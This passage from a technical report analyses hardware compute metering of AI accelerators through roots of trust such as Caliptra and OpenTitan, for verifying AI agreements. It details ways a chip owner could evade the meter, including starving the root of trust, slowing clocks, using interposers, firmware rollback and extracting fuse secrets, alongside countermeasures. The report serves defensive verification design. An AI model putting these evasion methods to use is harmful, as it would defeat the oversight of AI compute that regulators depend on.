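| OpenTitan Darjeeling | Own processor and memory; mailboxes that don't expose its memory | The same shared processor, plus shared memory that the chipmaker must protect |
| AMD's Secure Processor | Own processor inside the GPU | AMD publishes little about the GPU version |
| Nvidia's GSP and SEC2 | Own processors; confidential computing hides most registers from the host | Counting and signing might happen on different processors |
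| Pluton | Own block on a PC processor | No datacenter accelerator appears to contain it |

### When the owner is the one being checked

Datacenter security usually treats the owner as the party to protect. Caliptra, for example, has two 16-byte fuse slots that the owner can fill with random data after delivery. The chip mixes this data into its keys, so anyone who copied its factory secret earlier cannot impersonate the chip. CHIPS Alliance expects the owner to do this in a "clean room environment". This procedure assumes that the owner wants the chip's identity to be genuine.

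Confidential computing is closer to metering, because its customers don't trust the company that runs the server. But a customer can refuse to send data to a chip that fails attestation, so an attacker gains nothing by disabling the root of trust. The owner of a metered chip does gain, because if the accelerator still works with its root of trust switched off, the owner can avoid metering without stealing a key or forging a signature.

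The owner also has plenty of time to attack the chip. CHIPS Alliance worries most about supply-chain attackers, who have "essentially unlimited time to glitch the chip", meaning to disturb its voltage, clock or surroundings so that it makes a mistake the attacker can use. A datacenter owner may keep an accelerator for years, and has thousands of identical ones to practise on.

### What Caliptra's threat model covers

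CHIPS Alliance assumes that a physical attacker has unrestricted access to the interfaces, connectors and ports of the chip that contains Caliptra. Non-invasive attacks are in scope. Invasive attacks, which involve opening the package or removing layers of the chip, are out of scope. The threat model excludes any attack that requires removing the package lid, the cover over the silicon. The physical attacks in scope are:

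| Type | Observing the chip | Disturbing the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic | Recording what it radiates, from radio to ultraviolet | Directing radiation at it |
| Electrical | Measuring signals at its external pins | Altering those signals |
| Temperature | Watching parts of it warm and cool | Heating it above 100 °C or pouring liquid nitrogen over it |
| Sound | Listening to it | Not listed |

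Designers have to consider any attack that is in scope, but a particular chip may still fail to resist it. Using the lid to define scope is also awkward for accelerators that ship with their silicon exposed for better cooling. A laser aimed at bare silicon counts as radiation and requires no lid removal, so this attack would seem to be in scope for those accelerators but not for ones with a lid.

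CHIPS Alliance still wants some protection against people who open the package, so its specification calls for fuses that nobody can read without destroying the chip. This would help a meter a great deal. If an owner could copy the secrets from a working accelerator without damaging it, a server could sign low totals in that accelerator's name while the accelerator trained a model with its real meter cut off. If extracting the secrets destroys the chip, the stolen identity is useful only if the owner has an unregistered accelerator to replace the destroyed one.

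The key that decrypts the fuse secrets may be the same in every chip of a model, although CHIPS Alliance prefers a different key for each chip. It warns that any secret shared by every chip will lose its value within a number of quarters, because an attacker can take one chip apart without raising an alarm. An owner with thousands of accelerators could easily spare one.

### Starving a sound root of trust

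A root of trust can be free of flaws and still produce no records, because it relies on the rest of the chip to keep it running. CHIPS Alliance lists what a chipmaker must supply to Caliptra, which makes the dependence easy to see:

| What the rest of the chip controls | What CHIPS Alliance asks for | What could go wrong for a meter |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Caliptra must not lose power separately from the whole chip | If the chipmaker ignored this, the accelerator could run with its meter off |
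| Reset | At power-on, the chip must wait at least 10 clock cycles before releasing Caliptra from reset | The rule sets no maximum, so Caliptra could stay in reset |
| Clock | The clock must come from an oscillator on the chip, which should resist attempts to stop, speed up or disturb it | A stopped clock stops the meter, and a slow one delays its readings |
| Fuse values | ROM code or fixed circuits must deliver them | Caliptra waits for them and cannot start until the chip confirms delivery |
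| Working memory | The chipmaker must supply it and clear it at power-on | Faulty memory can cause an error that only a full restart clears |
| Mailbox requests | The chip must follow the mailbox protocol | If no request arrives, Caliptra signs nothing |

The chipmaker's circuits and firmware control these settings, so an owner could change them only through a flaw in that firmware, help from the chipmaker or a physical attack. But the evidence that a chip meets the requirements is weak. CHIPS Alliance accepts a statement of conformance for each of its nine reset and clock requirements, and asks for tests on finished silicon only for some of the fuse requirements. A verifier who distrusted both the owner and the chipmaker would want tests of the resets and clocks too.

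Slowing the clock would be harder to notice than stopping it. Suppose a metering application reads a 32-bit cycle counter once a second, using a timer set for a 400 MHz clock. If the clock slows to 133 MHz, the readings come three seconds apart. On a 2 GHz accelerator, the counter then overflows between readings and the meter misses about 72% of the work. But the chip would count only 20 minutes for every hour on the verifier's clock, so regular quotes would reveal the slowdown.

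Another component on the chip could starve the meter by holding the lock on Caliptra's mailbox. Permitted requesters get the mailbox first come, first served, and CHIPS Alliance warns that a requester that never releases the lock will block the others indefinitely. Caliptra's firmware can force the lock open, but CHIPS Alliance does not require it to. A metering design should require the firmware to do so after a set time.

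Subsystem mode gives the MCU many of these controls, including reset control. Fewer controllers could then stop Caliptra from running, but the metering code would share a processor with the code that manages resets. OpenTitan's Darjeeling design is meant to be always on, but it too accepts reset requests from the rest of the chip. Earl Grey can keep running whatever the accelerator does, but it needs power from a circuit board that the owner controls.

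A chipmaker could make starving the root of trust pointless by holding the accelerator's compute units in reset whenever the root of trust, which contains the meter, is not running. This would take little circuitry, but a fault in a very small block could then stop an expensive accelerator. It would also be a step towards an off-switch, which many owners would refuse.

### Integrated and discrete placement

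CHIPS Alliance warns that an attacker can get past a discrete root of trust with an interposer, a device on the board's wiring. Typically, the discrete chip checks the firmware in flash memory before the main processor starts. An interposer can supply the genuine firmware for the check and different firmware when the processor loads its code, so the processor runs code that was never checked.

An interposer could alter usage counts in the same way if the accelerator sent them unsigned to a chip like Earl Grey. If the counts were signed, the interposer could only delay or discard them, but the accelerator would need an integrated root of trust to sign them.

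Petrie and Aarne add a supply-chain argument for integration. A block on the accelerator's own die is made in the same manufacturing step as the accelerator, but if a factory adds a separate part later, someone could divert some accelerators first. The drawbacks they list are that integration takes years, needs the accelerator maker's help, and cannot be done on existing accelerators. They also warn that spreading security functions throughout a chip would make outside audits difficult, and suggest putting them in a distinct block that the chipmaker can open for inspection, much as Caliptra does.

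Discrete chips are easier to test because a laboratory can buy one, attack it and publish results that apply to every chip of the same version. Caliptra's resistance to physical attack depends partly on the fuses, clock and layout that each chipmaker provides, so testing it in one accelerator reveals little about its resistance in another. Building the root of trust into the accelerator is still safer for the signing key and the path that carries the counts, which an owner would have most reason to attack.

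### What outside testers found

*Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023) reports a review of Caliptra's firmware that the security company NCC Group did for Microsoft. Two consultants spent 30 person-days in August and September 2023 examining the source code of the ROM and the later firmware. They did not examine a manufactured chip.

A review of Caliptra produced 26 findings, none of them critical. Two were high-risk, five medium, six low and 13 informational. One high-risk finding was an isolation failure. Caliptra shared a hashing engine with the rest of the chip, and hostile firmware elsewhere on the chip could interfere while Caliptra was using it. Caliptra might then have verified a genuine firmware image but run a malicious one. The reviewers recommended closing the engine to the rest of the chip. Under CHIPS Alliance's version 2.0.3 rules, only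 Caliptra may use it.

The other high-risk finding was in DPE, Caliptra's key-derivation service. A request in one context could change the key that Caliptra used in another context, so a signature might not match its certificate. In a meter, this flaw could have made genuine usage records fail verification.

One finding, rated medium risk, may be more serious for metering. The reviewers found several ways to use up DPE's limited supply of contexts, which would stop other requesters from getting one. They noted that the importance of such denial-of-service problems depends on the threat model. If a meter signs with a DPE key, a block that used up the contexts could stop it from signing any records.

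In October 2023, Kisliakov and colleagues checked the fixes and concluded that the Caliptra team had corrected everything. Their table of findings, however, marks one informational item as "risk accepted". The review was also limited in ways that matter here:

- Caliptra's firmware had only software defences against glitching, which tried to detect skipped function calls and added random delays. They covered only part of the ROM and none of the later firmware. The reviewers thought such defences had limited value, because an attacker who keeps the device can go on trying until one attempt works. They recommended adding hardware sensors for abnormal voltage or timing.
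- The firmware contained hundreds of "unsafe" blocks, sections of Rust code where the language's normal memory checks don't fully apply. The reviewers did not have time to examine them all.
- They pointed out that in what is now passive mode, Caliptra cannot measure the component that loads its firmware. That component is the real root of trust for the chip's measurements, so a verifier has to trust it as well.
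- The work came before version 1.0 and long before the subsystem, so it did not cover the MCU, where a meter would most likely run.

The best evidence on physical attacks concerns OpenTitan. *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes tests by Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, on engineering and production versions of Earl Grey. The researchers assumed a very strong attacker with physical access. They opened the packages with chemical etching and precision milling, then used the light that the circuits emit to locate the important parts.

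Researchers tested OpenTitan's Ibex processor, memory, big-number accelerator and other cryptographic blocks in separate stages. They tried to extract keys through side channels, such as the chip's power use, and to cause errors with lasers and electromagnetic pulses. lowRISC supplied special firmware for the tests. The researchers had removed the packaging over the chip, which puts these attacks outside Caliptra's threat model.

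The results are published in much less detail than the methods. Fraunhofer AISEC calls the security model "robust" but gives no success rates, attempt counts or list of weaknesses. The laboratory site is certified at EAL7, the highest assurance level in the Common Criteria security standard, but the certificate does not cover the chip.

According to Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)*, the evaluation led to "several hardening measures and tooling improvements" for future chips. It is unclear whether the chips already in Chromebooks have all of these improvements. The institute became an official OpenTitan testing partner in 2026. Its test tools are open source, so a verifier could pay another laboratory to repeat the work. Darjeeling would need its own tests, because it is built into other companies' chips and uses different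 manufacturing processes.

Published attacks have also broken AMD's Secure Processor and other vendors' security processors. Petrie and Aarne reported that, as of April 2025, Nvidia did not claim that its confidential computing could withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

### What international verification would require

Petrie and Aarne want a system for verifying AI agreements to block non-invasive attacks outright, because an owner who finds one can repeat it across many machines. Caliptra's threat model has the same aim. For invasive attacks, they propose a secure enclosure around the hardware, and distinguish two kinds:

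- A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that someone has opened it. This deters a covert owner, who wants to cheat without being caught.
- A tamper-responsive enclosure detects the attempt and permanently disables the accelerator. This is necessary against an overt owner, who does not mind being caught.

They consider tamper evidence sufficient for verifying past use, which is what a meter does. Promises about future use would need a tamper response, because otherwise an owner could openly break the promise and keep computing.

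None of the five candidates appears to include either kind of enclosure around the accelerator. The closest existing products are small cryptographic processors rated level 4, the highest level of the US standard FIPS 140. Petrie and Aarne counted four such products in April 2025, from IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no public break of these devices, although an older IBM processor had been broken, and it was unclear whether the current ones would withstand an attack by a state. An accelerator would be harder to enclose because it gives off far more heat.

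The enclosure could surround a single chip, a circuit board or a whole rack. Enclosing the board would also protect the wiring to a discrete root of trust, which would remove much of the objection to Earl Grey. But technicians would have to open the enclosure for repairs, and the owner could pass off tampering as an authorised repair. Petrie and Aarne suggest using seals and round-the-clock cameras, as in nuclear monitoring. Some older seals can apparently be defeated, but defeating them on a large share of a datacenter's accelerators without detection would be difficult.

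A cheating owner might not need to alter a large share of its chips, however. An accelerator that performs 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second can do about 1.6 × 10²² in 90 days, so about 640 of them could reach the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ in that time. If a team needed a day to open and alter one chip, ten teams could alter all 640 in about nine weeks. Ansari's point that altering thousands of chips is implausibly expensive is therefore weaker for a run of this size. For a run of 10²⁶ operations, the same ten teams would need about 21 months to alter the chips.

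Random inspections would make up for much of this. If an owner had altered 640 chips in a fleet of 100,000, an inspector who examined 500 chips at random would have about a 96% chance of picking at least one of them. If the inspector recognised only half of the altered chips, the chance of catching the owner would fall to about 80%.

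## Who can change the metering firmware, and who controls the keys?

An owner who can load metering code that undercounts doesn't need to open the chip. All the candidate designs check a signature before they run new firmware, but they differ in whose signature they accept. Caliptra's core requires two, one from the chip's vendor and one from its owner. AMD, Nvidia and Microsoft each sign the firmware for their own security processors, with no second signature required. In OpenTitan, whoever holds the owner role signs the applications, which would be a problem for metering if that were the metered company.

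### What Caliptra's two signatures block

CHIPS Alliance requires both the vendor, meaning the chipmaker, and the owner to sign every release of the core's firmware. AMD and Nvidia would each sign the shared code with their own keys. The chipmaker burns a hash of its public keys into the fuses at the factory. When the chip powers on, the ROM checks the keys in the firmware image against that hash, then verifies both signatures.

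Requiring the vendor's signature stops the owner from running their own code. Requiring the owner's signature as well stops the vendor, or someone who has stolen the vendor's key, from putting new code on chips the owner has already bought, such as those in a cloud company's servers.

The owner's check is effective only if the owner burns a hash of their own public keys into the fuses too. If those fuses are blank, the ROM takes the owner's key from the firmware image, so anyone who prepares an image can supply their own key. Either way, the chip's certificates depend on the owner's key, so a verifier can detect if it changes.

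Requiring the owner's signature on firmware can be a problem for metering because the owner can block corrections to the meter. If the vendor discovers that its meter misses work in a new number format and releases a fix, the owner, who benefits from the error, can decline to sign the new version.

If the owner's signature were not required, a vendor, or a government that could compel the vendor, might install code that copied the owner's data or stopped its chips. Owners worried about this would resist metering altogether. Keeping both signatures and letting the verifier set a deadline, after which it rejects records from the old firmware, is simpler. The chip's certificates carry the firmware's security version number, so the owner cannot hide a delayed update.

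Two signatures also add nothing when one company is both vendor and owner, as Google is with its TPUs. An agreement could then give the company and the verifier joint control of the owner's key, so that both had to sign. But this would let the verifier delay urgent security fixes.

### The manifest for the MCU's firmware

A meter would most likely run on the MCU, where the rules are different. Caliptra approves the MCU's firmware against the signed manifest, which can list up to 127 hashes. The owner must always sign the manifest, but CHIPS Alliance lets the vendor waive its signature by leaving its manifest key blank, clearing a flag and signing that choice with its main firmware key. A vendor that does this no longer controls which firmware the chip's other processors run.

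On such a chip, the metered company alone could choose the MCU's firmware, including the meter. A metering scheme should therefore require vendors to keep the flag set. Even with the flag unset, false records would not pass as genuine if the chip reported the MCU's firmware hash, because the hash would match no version the verifier had approved. But the verifier would still have no valid count of the chip's work.

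### Going back to an old version

Each Caliptra release carries a security version number, and the fuses hold the lowest number that the chip accepts. To prevent rollback, the ROM rejects any release with a lower number, even if it has both signatures.

The minimum firmware version rises only when somebody burns another fuse. If the fuses set the minimum at 5 and the vendor fixes the meter in version 7, the owner can go back to version 5 or 6 until someone raises the minimum to 7. Another fuse switches off the rollback check and is meant for servers in which a separate root of trust handles rollback. CHIPS Alliance allows people to burn both kinds of fuse after the chip has left the factory, and each chipmaker designs the authorisation for doing so.

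The verifier can work around this because the first firmware stage's certificate gives both the fuse's number and the firmware's number. It should set its own minimum for the firmware's number and ignore the fuse's.

Revoking a leaked signing key has the same weakness. Each chip recognises up to four vendor keys for elliptic-curve signatures, and burning a fuse disables one of them. If the vendor's current keys leaked to the owner, the owner could produce both signatures and would have a strong reason not to burn the fuse. The ROM records in PCR 0 which vendor key it used, so a verifier could reject quotes that rely on a leaked one.

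### Finding out whether a bad version ran

Caliptra can update its own firmware without restarting the chip, so other versions may have run since power-on. PCR 2 holds a measurement of the current runtime firmware, and PCR 3 accumulates measurements of every version since power-on. CHIPS Alliance explains the difference using three versions, of which A and C are presumed good and B is known to be bad.

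Take two chips that both started with A and now run C, but only one of which passed through B. In the toy hash from the start of this report, let the measurements of A, B and C be 150, 420 and 733:

| Versions since power-on | PCR 2 | PCR 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A, C | 733 | 398 |
| A, B, C | 733 | 377 |

PCR 2 is the same on both chips, while PCR 3 differs. To find out whether B has run, a verifier sends a nonce and checks the reply in this order:

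1. It checks that the certificates lead back to a chip it recognises.
2. It checks the measurement of the first firmware stage, which measures the runtime firmware.
3. It checks which runtime firmware is running now. If it is B, the verifier rejects the reply, because B could lie about everything that follows.
4. If it is A or C, the verifier can believe the value of PCR 3 that the firmware reports. It replays the log of updates and compares the result with that value.
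5. It looks for B in the log.
6. It checks that the key whose certificate contains PCR 3 also signed the nonce, so the reply is fresh.

If the owner deletes B from the second chip's log, the log replays to 398, but PCR 3 holds 377. B could not have hidden its presence either. While running, it could have altered measurements in Caliptra's working memory, but according to CHIPS Alliance it could not have changed PCR 3 or made A or C misreport that register's value.

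OSV's *CVE-2026-5818* (2026) describes a flaw in some Caliptra 2.0 and 2.1 releases that could let new MCU firmware bypass Caliptra's check during a live update.

But PCR 3 covers only the time since power-on, so an owner could run B for a week, cut the power and start again with C. Only a quote taken during that week would show that B had run. If B ran, the verifier should also distrust the usage total, because B may have cleared the meter's PCR.

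### Control in the other designs

In OpenTitan, the "silicon creator", which makes the chip, signs the first updatable code, and the "silicon owner" signs the code that runs after it, including applications. The current owner can authorise a transfer of ownership to another company. The new owner's keys then replace the old ones, and the chip derives new secrets so that neither owner can use the other's.

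A metering application would need only the silicon owner's signature, so a datacenter company that held the silicon owner role could write and sign its own meter. The parties could prevent this by assigning the role to the vendor or the verifier, even though the datacenter company owned the accelerator. The company could not then take over the role without the holder's authorisation.

AMD, Nvidia and Microsoft each keep sole control over signing their firmware, which removes the owner's formal veto over updates but concentrates trust in one company. The owner can still block updates in practice, because new firmware reaches the chip through a driver, a flash update or an operating system that the owner runs.

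| Where the meter runs | Who signs the metering code | What the owner could do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Caliptra core | Vendor and owner | Block a new version |
| Caliptra's MCU | Owner, and the vendor unless it waives its signature | Block a new version; choose the code if the vendor has waived |
| OpenTitan | Silicon owner | Write the meter, unless another party holds that role |
| AMD's Secure Processor | AMD | Delay installing a new version |
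| Nvidia's GSP | Nvidia | Keep using an older driver |
| Pluton | Microsoft | Block Windows updates |

### What open design files prove

Open files let a verifier look for flaws and backdoors without the vendor's permission. With open firmware, a verifier can also prove what a chip is running. Each Caliptra release identifies the exact version of its source code, so a verifier can compile that version and compare hashes without the vendor's help, provided that the same source always compiles to the same bytes.

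Hardware can't be checked this way. A chip cannot hash its own circuits, and a chipmaker that altered the design could make the altered chip give all the expected answers. CHIPS Alliance publishes the logical design, but its scope excludes several later parts of making the chip, including the physical layout's defences, the analog blocks, the foundry's own components and the first tests and setup after manufacture.

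A verifier could take some chips apart and compare their circuits with the published design. A circuit the vendor added to the production masks would be in every chip made from them, so a few samples might be enough. But a small addition would be hard to recognise among the billions of transistors in a modern accelerator, and the open files describe only Caliptra, which is a tiny part of the chip.

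The metering firmware could also remain closed source, because chipmakers do not have to release the code they add to the MCU. A verifier could then confirm that every chip ran the same metering program without knowing what the program counted. The vendor could solve this by letting the verifier read and compile the source code in confidence. The counters and their wiring would need a separate review.

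### The device key from factory to retirement

A Caliptra chip's identity starts with a secret in its fuses. The factory can have the chip generate the secret, supply it from outside or combine the two. For a meter, it is best for the chip to generate the secret, because equipment that supplied secrets could give two chips the same one. The verifier would then mistake the two chips for one, and the second could work unmetered.

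The ROM derives the factory identity key from this secret, and the vendor signs a certificate for the key. This certificate never expires and nobody can renew it. The verifier has to trust the vendor to certify only real chips, since a vendor could also certify a key that existed only in software. CHIPS Alliance warns that with Caliptra 1.0, an attacker in the supply chain could submit their own key for the vendor to certify. Version 2.0 protects the integrity of certificate requests.

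When a buyer adds random data to the two spare fuse slots, the chip gets a new local key at its next restart. CHIPS Alliance expects the owner to register that key and then stop trusting the factory key to certify any other. With metering, the verifier would also have to keep a register of the local keys it accepts, because nobody can revoke a local key's certificate individually. Without that register, an attacker who had copied the factory secret could pass off a second local key as the result of an ordinary key change.

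Resale changes the keys again, because they depend on the owner's signing key. The factory identity stays the same, so a verifier that had recorded it could track an accelerator from one owner to the next.

At retirement, someone can destroy the secret by burning all its fuse bits to 1. This protects against a thief who recovers the chip from scrap, but the accelerator might still work, so an owner could declare a chip retired, destroy its key and keep using it. The verifier would need evidence that the owner had scrapped the accelerator itself.

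### Signatures for a chip that will serve for years

An accelerator bought now may still be running in the early 2030s, with the same ROM and any signature hardware fixed in its silicon. Its designers therefore have to choose signature algorithms that will stay secure that long.

Caliptra 2.x signs each of its certificates twice, once with ECDSA on the P-384 elliptic curve and once with ML-DSA-87, the strongest version of a lattice-based standard designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. Firmware also needs two signatures, one using ECDSA and the other using either ML-DSA-87 or LMS, an older scheme built only from hash functions.

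Each LMS key in Caliptra can sign 32,768 times, which is plenty for firmware, but a meter that signed once a minute would use up a key in 23 days. OpenTitan's Earl Grey checks its boot firmware with SLH-DSA, a newer hash-based standard without that practical limit. SLH-DSA signatures are at least 7,856 bytes long and slow to produce, so they also suit firmware better than frequent usage records.

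Two signatures are safer than one only if the verifier requires both, because a verifier that accepted either would be only as safe as the weaker algorithm. Sending both kinds of Caliptra quote would take less than a third more data than sending the ML-DSA quote alone.

Recent findings have made this precaution more urgent. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the affected algorithms, so it is unclear from the statement whether ECDSA is one of them. They said the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which include ML-DSA and SLH-DSA.

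Two days earlier, NIST (2026) had said it remained confident in those standards after assessing the results Anthropic had reported, and had urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their move to the standards. The results were presumably Anthropic's November papers on lattices, which the joint statement describes as unrelated to the new weaknesses.

Those papers bear more directly on ML-DSA. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, describes a new quantum attack on some lattice problems. Against ML-DSA, the attack would need vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which are already impractical, but the panel expects it to improve. The panel recommends using the highest security level an application can support, combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, and designing systems so that any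 one scheme can be replaced quickly.

Caliptra 2.x follows the first two recommendations. The third is harder for it to follow because its ML-DSA engine is a fixed circuit. The choice between ML-DSA and LMS for firmware is probably permanent too, because the hash fused at the factory covers the vendor's keys for only one of them. OpenTitan's programmable accelerator could run a new algorithm after a firmware update, although OpenTitan's ROM could not change. The US National Security Agency has warned that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*).

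Chips with Caliptra 1.x are in the weakest position because they have no post-quantum hardware for signing their quotes. ECDSA is known to be vulnerable to a large quantum computer, and *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) reports that US federal agencies have until 2031 to complete the transition to post-quantum cryptography. Anyone who could break ECDSA in practice could work out a chip's private key from its public certificate and sign any compute total they liked.

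The verifier could add a date and its own post-quantum signature to each record on arrival. Someone who later broke ECDSA could forge new records but could not backdate them, so the records received before then would keep their value.
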